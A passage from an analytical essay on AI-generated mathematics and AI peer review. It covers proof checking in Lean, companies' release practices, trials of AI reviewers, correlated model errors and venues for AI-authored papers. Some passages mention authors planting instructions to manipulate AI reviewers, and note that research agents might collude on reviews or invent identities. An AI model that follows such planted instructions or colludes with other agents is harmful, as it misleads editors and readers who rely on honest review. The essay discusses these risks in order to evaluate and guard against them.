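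De Millo and his colleagues were right that reading and reusing proofs is valuable. Mathematicians also learn methods this way that they can apply to the next problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understood it yet. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and has drafted an explanation of the methods. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) suggests that someone may yet find a much shorter proof, as happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

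The Clay Institute still requires more than a formal proof for its prize. A solution must appear in a recognised publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Because the prize is for advancing mathematics, the institute could reasonably wait for people to learn something from the proof, though two years is a long time to wait for reassurance about a proof that several programs have checked.

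Checking large results with several programs is becoming standard. On November 23 OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently, similar to the more famous P ≠ NP. Both proofs came with Lean files, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had already passed three independently written checkers.

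### When the headline claims more than the theorem

Mathematicians could compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had agreed on years earlier. Many claims have no such agreed statement. In November OpenAI gave a group of outside mathematicians and physicists 1,147 pages about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between subatomic particles. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to produce a rigorous version of this theory with a particular property. The group mainly checked whether the Lean theorems agreed with the claims in ordinary language. It kept the material confidential during the check, then released it after criticism.

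Peter Woit, who writes a mathematical physics blog at Columbia University, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the material falls well short of what OpenAI announced. The company described one part as an existence proof for a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Woit points out that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. He also disputes that another part solves half of the prize problem. The group replied that an important, unsolicited claim needed careful checking before anyone distributed it. Woit answered that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so keeping the proof secret only prevented others from challenging it.

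The theorems in those files may all be correct. The dispute is about whether they describe the physics the announcement mentioned, and a referee would need to know the physics to decide. Woit himself thinks mathematics is in a better position. He writes that it may be worth digging through a paper's bad prose if it contains a Lean-verified proof of something new and important.

A result can also be stronger than its announcement suggests. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, outside researchers reported on December 4 that an AI-generated OpenAI paper solves a harder problem than intended. The paper concerns the smallest circuits that can carry out certain computations. Those who noticed included Or Zamir, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University. The result was already public, but recognizing what it meant required knowledge of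 the field.

On the same day, OpenAI published six manuscripts disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct infinitely many spaces that have the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere but can't be smoothly reshaped into the standard one. Paul Wedrich, a mathematician at the University of Hamburg, said in 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) that, as he understood it, there were two proofs, and one of the constructions appeared to have been confirmed in Lean. Even a specialist could not immediately tell how much Lean had checked, which is a good reason to require every paper to state this plainly.

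### Releasing proofs that nobody understands

The Advisory Group had asked for such a statement in September. More than 600 mathematicians answered its call for views on how companies should release results. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) makes different recommendations depending on whether anyone understands the work.

The group sees no need for new rules when a mathematician fully understands a paper and is responsible for it. The mathematician should post a preprint, submit the paper to a peer-reviewed journal and give talks. The company has to do more when nobody yet understands a result. The table compares the group's main requests with OpenAI's October release.

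| What the Advisory Group asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Set up a procedure for citations and promised to improve them in future releases |
| Write each proof in the style of a normal paper | Published some papers that experts couldn't follow, and promised clearer ones in future |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub while looking for alternatives |
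| Give the model's name, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Summarised the reasoning for ten families and gave an average computing cost, but no model name or prompts |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Formalised about 42% of the main results |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed on | Gave figures for the number of problems attempted |
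| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, without directing it | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the group did not endorse the findings. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group called publication a first step towards human understanding of the results.

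Most of these requests move work from readers to the company. That seems fair, since the company can formalise a proof with its own models in hours, while a referee might need months to check it by hand. A university mathematician with less computing power would find formalising harder, but the group's recommendations are for AI companies.

The group also opened its recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The Association for Human Mathematics emphasized this request. In its *Statements* (2026), the association accuses OpenAI of ignoring the group's central premise, rejects the idea that the release advances mathematics, and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. It says that mathematicians did not ask for this work and that releasing more than 700 files at once is "a demonstration of power".

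OpenAI argues in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the results let others make further progress, and that it has to test unreleased models on research problems to build better tools for scientists. It also says it is working to release the model responsibly. The Advisory Group supports part of this case. It wants companies to publish significant results as soon as possible, because otherwise a doctoral student might spend three years on a problem that a company had already solved.

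The association's objection is strongest against the unformalised papers. Their readers have neither a checked proof nor an author who can explain the argument, so any work they put in may be wasted. A formalised theorem is useful at once, even if its proof is unreadable, because mathematicians often use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. Announcing the verified papers first, as Townsend suggested, would have given mathematicians those theorems immediately and spared them much of the sorting. It would not have satisfied the association, which wants a science centred on human understanding and would still object to how OpenAI produced the results.

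Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. It says that authors should together understand their paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, unless the paper assigns separate roles, and that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this. By that standard, Alpöge could not yet write an ordinary paper about his whole proof, although the theorem is certain. The standard is still useful because a paper also makes claims that Lean doesn't check, such as what the theorem means and whose ideas the proof uses.

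Meeting it will take a lot of work for which mathematicians have traditionally received little credit. Universities have mainly hired and promoted people for proving theorems first. The summit wants universities to give less credit for being first when an AI tool can produce the argument with little effort, and to reward people who turn verified AI proofs into readable mathematics. A young mathematician who spent two years reducing Alpöge's 17 million lines to 80 clear pages could then get a job for that work without having proved anything new.

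## Can AI systems act as the reviewers?

Outside mathematics, no program can certify a paper's main claim the way Lean certifies a theorem, so a reviewer has to judge it. The best argument for giving AI that job is speed. The organisers of AAAI-26 recruited 28,000 people to review its papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that their AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. If agents keep writing papers in hours, only AI reviewers can keep up.

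Many reviewers already use AI, whether or not their conference intends it. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram's developer that flagged about 16,000 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 (21%) as entirely AI-generated. A conference without an official AI reviewer may therefore still receive thousands of AI-written reviews, and its editors won't know which model wrote each one.

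An AI reviewer can advise a human reviewer, check specific claims, or decide whether to accept a paper. A system good enough for one of these jobs may be unfit for another. For example, bad advice is less serious than a wrong rejection, because the human reviewer can ignore it while the author has to abide by the decision.

### Advising human reviewers

The best-controlled evidence comes from ICLR 2025, where Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for AI feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It suggested changes that only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama,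 a family of language models. The feedback pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews without knowing which version was revised, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. The team chose these pairs from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was smaller. Authors also wrote slightly longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in that group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

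The trial shows that AI can get reviewers to state their criticisms more clearly, but not that the reviewers caught more errors, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve existing criticisms and not to add any. The system could have helped a reviewer of the plant-disease paper turn "the experiments are weak" into a useful request, but it would not have pointed out the missing fifth run.

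AAAI-26 went further and had an AI system write complete reviews. These were clearly labelled, included no score and replaced no human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code and search the web, and it criticised its draft review before producing the final version.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more than human reviews did and contained more technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

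The survey drew 5,834 voluntary responses, which may not be representative of a conference with 75,000 authors. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper. This eases the worry that they would simply defer to it, but it also suggests that the reviews had a limited effect. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether decisions improved.

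Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by planting 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. It did worst on flaws related to significance, finding 45%. The stage devoted to significance had found 53%, so the final review left out some of the flaws found at that stage.

### Deciding which papers to accept

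The AI Scientist, whose paper did well enough for a workshop, includes an automated reviewer that writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's own, and Sakana AI announced that the reviewer "matches human performance."

This claim rests partly on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing would score about 50%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, whose decisions its model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66%, based on the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, but they and the automated reviewer made opposite mistakes.

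| | Share accepted, of the papers the conference rejected | Share rejected, of the papers the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% |

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and accepts 320, which is ICLR's rate. At the error rates in the table, a second human committee would accept about 270 of the 1,000, and the automated reviewer would accept about 620, which would benefit an operator submitting many weak papers. The automated reviewer might be more useful for picking out papers to reject. It would reject about 380, of which the conference would have accepted only about 55, and an editor could check those rejections for mistakes.

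Even perfect agreement with human decisions would not show that an AI reviewer is right. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Human reviewers also share some weaknesses, and an AI system that copied the *BMJ*'s reviewers perfectly would miss the same seven in ten planted errors.

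AI reviewers may be more consistent than people. *APRES* (2026) reports that many pairs of AI committees disagreed less often than the two NeurIPS committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of papers. But committees can easily be consistent without being accurate, since two that accept every paper never disagree.

### What AI reviewers miss

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether AI reviewers notice when a paper's conclusions don't follow from its results. They used AI to edit published papers so that the evidence no longer supported the claims. For example, one paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the edited version also claimed a 7% gain that no experiment had shown. Reviews of the edited papers should have been harsher, with more comments on soundness, but on average the flaws had no significant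 effect. An AI reviewer could still have noticed a few of the flaws without shifting the average, and the models tested are now old.

Newer models do better, at least when someone tells them what to look for. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and gave the preprints to 12 AI reviewers. The best caught 81% of the errors in machine-learning papers, and another caught 71% in astrophysics papers. The worst caught between 1% and 2%. Given the same one-sentence request to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. An editor who receives an AI review therefore needs to know which model wrote it and what instructions it had.

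These figures look much better than the 30% or so that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught, but the tasks were different. The *BMJ* errors were mostly weaknesses in how a trial was designed or analysed. Zubeldia and colleagues planted wrong numbers, faulty equations, misrepresented citations and internal contradictions, and did not test for problems such as missing control groups.

Their results also suggest that an AI reviewer could easily correct the plant-disease paper's spelling and miss the fifth run. In the machine-learning papers, the nine more capable reviewers found an average of 71% of planted typos and repeated words, but only 45% of a group of more serious errors that included contradictions between methods and results, like the one in the plant-disease paper.

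For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about unaltered papers were clearly wrong. But among the more capable systems, 30% of the complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so a human reviewer who passed them on unchecked would waste a lot of authors' time.

AI reviewers can also invent material they are supposed to assess. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had supplied. When the researchers supplied the figures, scores rose slightly and the reviewers detected fewer errors.

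None of these tests involved an author trying to fool the reviewer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did test deliberate manipulation, and it often succeeded against AI reviewers, including the paper's own system. Some authors have already tried such manipulation at real conferences. A trick that fools one human reviewer may not fool the next, but if many journals use the same AI reviewer, one trick could work at all of them. High average accuracy offers little protection, because dishonest authors will look for the cases where the system fails. This is a strong reason not to let an AI reviewer accept papers by itself.

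### When reviewers share blind spots

An editor might hope to solve the problem by using two AI reviewers. Suppose each misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time. If they always err together, both miss it 30% of the time and the second reviewer adds nothing. Most pairs will fall somewhere in between:

chance that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

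Here m is the chance that each reviewer misses the flaw, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six reviewing systems on the astrophysics papers and found correlations between about 0.2 and 0.54. With m at 30%, those correlations give a 13% to 20% chance that both reviewers miss the flaw. A second AI reviewer is therefore worth having, but it helps less than a fully independent one, which would lower the chance to 9%.

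Two of the best systems, Skepthical and Claude Code, overlapped very little on errors in citations and numbers, with a correlation of only about 0.04. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical from several companies' models, including Claude. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and it was given the same detailed instructions. Skepthical had read the cited papers, while Claude Code had written programs to check the arithmetic. Using different methods can make reviewers more independent even when they share a model.

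Research on other tasks is less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors matched more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, so better AI reviewers may be less useful as checks on one another.

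*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably exaggerate the models' shared blind spots, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. A planted error in a paper is a fairer test because a careful reader could have found it.

Shared blind spots matter most when the author and the reviewer come from the same model family. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes over many papers and catches 70 of them before submission. An independent reviewer that also misses 30% would leave nine of the remaining 30. A second copy of the agent's model might leave all 30, because it tends to miss the same mistakes. The editor would then learn almost nothing from its favourable report. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's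 answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

Journals could ask operators which model did the research and choose a reviewer from a different company. This is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A journal would learn more by giving candidate reviewers the same papers with planted errors and measuring how often they miss the same errors.

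### Checking claims instead of imitating reviews

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that developers should stop training AI to imitate human reviews or predict human reviewers' scores. Human reviewers rarely have time to check a paper's claims thoroughly, so they rely partly on appearances, such as technical-looking prose or a small gain on a popular benchmark. An AI system trained to match their scores learns to rely on the same appearances. Authors can also easily use the system to practise producing them.

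You and colleagues express this in a simple model of how closely reviewers' scores follow the real value of papers:

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − v)² × n)

Suppose reviewers can properly verify half of the papers and judge the rest by appearances, with errors whose variance is four times the variance in the papers' real value. The correlation between their scores and the papers' real value is then 0.71. If submissions double and reviewers can't verify any more papers than before, the share they verify falls to a quarter and the correlation falls to 0.55. An AI system that imitates human scores produces more scores, but it doesn't increase the share of papers that are verified.

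The formula treats every score as a blend of verification and guesswork. If reviewers instead verify some papers completely and others not at all, (1 − v) should not be squared, and the two correlations become 0.58 and 0.50, a smaller decline from a lower starting level.

To raise v, You and colleagues want AI to link each claim to its evidence, run the code to look for common faults, repeat experiments from different random starting points, and search for conditions under which a result fails. An AI reviewer that verified claims would retrain the plant-disease paper's program from new starting points and would have a good chance of seeing another run collapse, whereas one that imitated human reviewers might praise the paper's practical value and ask for two more citations. The agents' journal that reran code already did some of this verification.

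The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues gives this approach some support. OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, caught fewer than 2% of the planted errors. It is also far smaller than the leading models, so imitating reviews may not be the only reason it did poorly. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which downloads the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did. An AI reviewer may not use a tool it has, so journals that want a particular check should require it.

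In machine learning, where the models apparently knew the literature better, reading the cited papers gave Skepthical no clear advantage. Its specialised mathematics check found only seven of the 31 mathematical errors reported in its astrophysics reviews, and models reading the whole paper found most of the rest. GPT-5.5 with a short checklist found 69% of all the astrophysics errors, compared with Skepthical's 71%. But about 17% of GPT-5.5's complaints about the unaltered papers were false, compared with about 3% of Skepthical's. Verification may therefore be useful mainly because it leaves human reviewers with fewer false complaints.

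Defenders of imitation argue that human judgements are the best available guide to a new paper because nobody knows the truth about it when it arrives. This argument is fair for importance, which no program can calculate, but weaker for claims that a program can test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature*'s family of journals. Pairs of scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how much it mattered. Part of the gap arises because the question about importance had three possible answers instead of two.

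Others would keep AI out of reviewing because of confidentiality and hidden bias. You et al. reply that human reviewers would then fall too far behind to catch up. Their argument is strongest for computational research. An AI reviewer can't repeat last summer's field trial, so v would barely rise for a paper on that trial, however many AI reviewers the journal used.

### Who answers for a machine's verdict?

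Conferences and journals mostly hold reviewers, like authors, responsible for whatever AI writes for them. ICLR does this and also requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, had two policies in 2026. One banned AI in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their reviews, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. Reviewers could say which policy they preferred, and authors could insist on the ban for their own papers.

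ICML then enforced the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) belonging to 398 of these reviewers. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They also said their method could catch only careless use, so the true number was probably higher.

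Agarwal and colleagues punished reviewers for breaking a promise. They stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews, some of which may have been good. The penalty was severe for those 398 reviewers because they had papers of their own at the conference, but it also affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the broken promise. The other 108 had no such papers and lost much less. An AI reviewer has nothing to lose, so this kind of enforcement works only while a person's name is on the review.

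The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (*JCI*) and its sister journal *JCI Insight* ban reviewers and editors from using AI. In a November editorial, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that a reviewer who uploads a manuscript may expose confidential work, and that the journals can't verify which tool a reviewer used. They worry that even a private system could carry ideas from the manuscript into the reviewer's own research. Their most important reason may be that they want an expert's opinion, since they say they could produce an AI review themselves if they wanted one.

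Confidentiality is a good reason to stop reviewers from choosing their own AI tools, but a weaker objection to a system that the journal runs itself under a contract that protects manuscripts. Jackson and colleagues already accept something similar, since the journals use AI software to check some papers for duplicated or manipulated images. That software checks only whether the images are genuine, and experts still judge the paper.

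When a journal runs its own AI reviewer, no individual reviewer signs the report, so the journal has to answer for it and authors need a way to object. AAAI-26 let authors reply to the AI review if their paper reached the second phase. Authors whose papers failed in the first phase received the AI review along with the rejection. Committee members had been free to use that review in making the decision, so the authors with most reason to object could do so only after the decision was made.

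A right of reply also doesn't help much if the report contains nothing to dispute. You and colleagues want AI reviewers to supply the commands they ran, the logs, and enough evidence for someone else to repeat the check. If an AI reviewer reports that retraining the plant-disease program gave 82.5%, and includes the code, the author can show that it used the wrong photographs, but if it writes only that the paper has "limited novelty," the author can do little except disagree. Asking the model to explain its verdict might not solve this, because the explanation might not reflect how it reached the verdict.

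An editor who can be questioned about the decision should then settle the dispute. The journal could also record how often authors' objections succeed, and stop using an AI reviewer that is wrong too often. But a research agent can write objections as easily as it writes papers, and could dispute every line of every report. Editors would need to insist that each objection include evidence they can check quickly, such as the result of a corrected rerun.

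## Should AI-generated work be judged in separate venues or after publication?

If AI agents can submit papers and dispute reviews on the same terms as human researchers, editors could soon have little time for the humans. Some researchers therefore favor separate venues for AI-generated papers, and others favor publishing papers first and reviewing them later. How well either plan works depends partly on what readers think publication means.

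### Two certificates in one

*Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a journal publishes a paper, it certifies both that the claim meets the field's standards and that a qualified person contributed enough to call the work theirs. Nobody needed to separate these while people did all the research, but an AI agent's paper can meet the field's standards without any person having contributed enough. On this view, reviewers who accept a sound paper have made no mistake, even if it later turns out that no person did the work.

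Under this proposal, quality and contribution would receive separate certificates. Reviewers would first judge quality as they do now, regardless of who or what produced the paper, and reject anything that falls short. They would then grade the contribution by asking whether the best automated system available at the time could have produced it from the existing literature.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
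|---|---|---|
| A | An automated system could have done it | A catalogue of which populations depression research has covered |
| B | A person had to supply judgement at some identifiable stage | Realising that teenagers in some cultures may report fewer symptoms because of stigma, which would distort a comparison between countries |
| C | The question itself went against what the field assumed, and current systems could not reliably have reached it | The 2017 paper that dropped a design then thought essential for models of language |

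An A is the lowest grade for human contribution, but a large replication study graded A can still be very useful, and a paper graded C can be wrong. To give reviewers something to compare a paper with, editorial boards would choose problems in each field, and an independent body would run the best available agents on them, perhaps every three months. Journals would publish the best results in slots reserved for fully automated work.

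The scheme doesn't depend on detecting AI-written text, because reviewers judge only whether an agent could have done the work. Someone who passes off an agent's routine paper as her own still gets an A. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues cite an early detector from OpenAI that caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Newer detectors do far better, but even a perfect one couldn't show who came up with a paper's idea.

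The scheme has so far been tested on only two submissions, both invented for the test. It would also work poorly for companies' private models. A model that nobody outside the company can run could write a paper well beyond the public benchmark and earn a C. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues would make companies disclose such a gap and let challengers dispute the grade. They accept that some credit will still be misassigned, but consider this tolerable because the claim itself would be sound.

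That reassurance relies on the first certificate, which they leave almost unchanged. The plant-disease paper would probably pass the quality review with its four good runs and then get its A. They say that readers need to know whether to trust a claim, not who produced it. Readers can tell whether to trust a theorem checked in Lean without knowing who produced it, but they mostly can't do this for last summer's field trial. The scheme also lets someone take part as an "idea-originator", who supplies the question without claiming to have verified the rest, and a reviewer would learn nothing by asking that person about the fifth run.

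Editors needn't adopt all of it. One could add the question about what an agent could have produced to the reviewers' form tomorrow.

### A conference with AI authors

Nobody has set up the reserved slots, but in October 2025 researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held a whole conference for AI-generated research. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* explains that the usual bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide what AI did, so this conference required AI authors. An AI system had to be the main contributor. People could offer ideas, check its output and give feedback, as long as they documented this. The rules excluded papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments by people, and included no stage for authors to reply or revise.

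Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that researchers submitted 315 papers, of which 62 were incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. No human expert assessed the 174 papers that averaged below 4.

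Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. Those shares imply that about 12% of these fully automated papers were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest. (*The Denario project* (2025), whose developers had one of the accepted papers, counts only five accepted papers as fully AI-generated, which would widen the gap.) A little human help may have made a large difference, because papers in which AI did more than half of every stage were about as common among accepted papers as among all submissions. However, authors estimated AI's share of the work themselves, and people who bother to intervene may also be more careful in other ways.

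People contributed most to the hypotheses and the experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. This division of labour is worrying because the missing run disappeared during the analysis.

The AI reviewers disagreed a lot. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini's 4.23. On the papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5 differed from the expert by 0.91 points on average and Gemini by 2.73, more than half the length of the scale. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless". The human reviewer of the same paper suspected that the experiments were unfinished, or that the paper showed only the good results. An author could have settled this, but the conference had no stage for putting questions to authors.

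Bianchi and colleagues also ran software that searched for every reference, and 56% of the papers had at least one reference it couldn't match. Another program detected instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers, neither of which was accepted. The organisers recommend that ordinary journals adopt a checklist like theirs, which records AI's share of the work at each stage. They have made all the papers and reviews public.

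Not everyone thought the conference should exist. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* quotes Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney, who said beforehand that "no human should mistake this for scholarship." This may be a fair description of the average submission. But the organisers had presented the conference as an experiment and expected errors, and few journals could say what share of their AI-assisted papers contain a doubtful reference.

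### Archives for agents' papers

Other venues have followed. The first International Conference on AI Scientists received 114 papers, 82 of them AI-generated, and accepted 42, according to *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes the platform that handled the submissions. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. CAISc 2026, another conference with AI authors and reviewers, took place online in July.

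AI-generated papers can also go in permanent archives, including ai.viXra, rxiVerse and ai-archive.io, all listed on Martin Monperrus's page *preprint servers of AI generated papers*. These archives differ mainly in how much they check. *ClawXiv* (2026) describes an archive that confirms that a paper's files are complete and properly signed, applies a minimal safety check, and leaves authors and readers to judge scientific quality.

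aiXiv does far more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *aiXiv*, describe a system in which AI reviewers look up related literature and suggest changes, and the author, human or AI, can revise and resubmit. Five AI reviewers then vote, and three votes are enough for publication. An accepted paper gets a permanent identifier, and its record credits the model's developer and any person who started the work. This restores the revision stage that Agents4Science left out.

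It also gives weak papers more chances. Suppose each of the five reviewers has a 30% chance of approving a weak paper, independently of the others. At least three will approve it about 16% of the time. If an agent submits it ten times and gets fresh votes each time, it has an 83% chance of getting in. Revision may have improved the paper by then, but unless the archive also publishes the failed votes, readers can't tell whether the paper got in because it improved or because it was submitted so many times.

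*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a different use for such venues. It presents MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, as a place to experiment with the rules of science. An organiser can copy an agent and put the copies under different rules, which is impossible with human scientists. For example, the organiser could make half of a group of identical agents register every run in advance, let the other half work freely, and have outsiders repeat both halves' results. The agents might also collude on reviews or invent identities, and it would be useful to discover this before they do it at a journal that doctors read.

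### Publish first, review afterwards

In 2023 the life-sciences journal *eLife* stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. According to eLife's *Scientific Publishing*, authors first post a preprint, and editors choose which preprints to review. The journal then publishes every paper it has reviewed, with the reviews and a short assessment. The assessment rates the importance of the findings from "useful" to "landmark" and the evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Authors can revise the paper and get a new assessment, or declare it final whenever they like.

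*eLife* lost its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, because it no longer accepted or rejected papers after review. Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for the journal, report that submissions fell from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025. Submissions fell by 80% in China and 18% in the UK, a difference they attribute to how heavily each country's employers rely on impact factors. Editors sent 35% of submissions to reviewers, up from 27%, so submissions of weaker papers seem to have fallen more. But the journal lost good papers too, since it reviewed 41% fewer. These changes are unusually direct evidence that authors respond to the reward for publishing.

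Readers got reviewed work sooner under eLife's model, with the median paper appearing alongside its reviews 96 days after submission. Reviewers rated the journal's papers about as highly as before. In *The eLife Model*, Adamson compared the first and final versions of 2,051 articles. The rating for evidence rose in 43.8% of them, and in more than three quarters of those that reviewers had first rated inadequate or incomplete. Authors declared only 3.6% final without revising.

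Those improvements come from papers whose authors completed a final version. Adamson left out 516 papers, nearly 18% of the original set, that had no final version by the end of 2025. Some of their authors were probably still working on them, but others may have given up.

### When nobody replies

For an agent's paper, one clear advantage of public reviews over rejection is that they stay attached to the paper. An operator can send a rejected paper to 20 journals without telling any of them about the others. If each has a 5% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Under *eLife*'s model, the first journal to review the paper publishes the reviewers' doubts, so later journals can see them. But editors decline to review about two thirds of papers, and those can still go elsewhere with no public reviews attached.

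An agent may be able to revise a paper quickly because it can rerun an experiment overnight, whereas a human team may need months and a new grant. If the operator keeps the agent available and saves its log, the plant-disease paper could be revised to include all five runs and go from "incomplete" to "solid" within a week.

An operator who has lost interest in a paper will not revise it. Readers would learn from the assessment that a run is missing, but they would learn little else from the paper. If someone finds in 2029 that half the photographs had the wrong labels, nobody will write the correction. A journal could ask for a named person who will answer questions for five years, and mark the paper clearly if that person stops replying. An identifier such as AICID would help readers find the operator but would not make the operator answer them.

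AI reviewers could do some of the reviewing. bioRxiv's *q.e.d Science* (2025) describes an AI tool that looks for gaps between a paper's claims and its data. Since November 2025, authors have been able to send their preprints to it directly from the server. But the tool's report is meant to help authors improve their papers, so it is no use for a paper whose author is no longer available to revise it.

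### Labels, errors and readers

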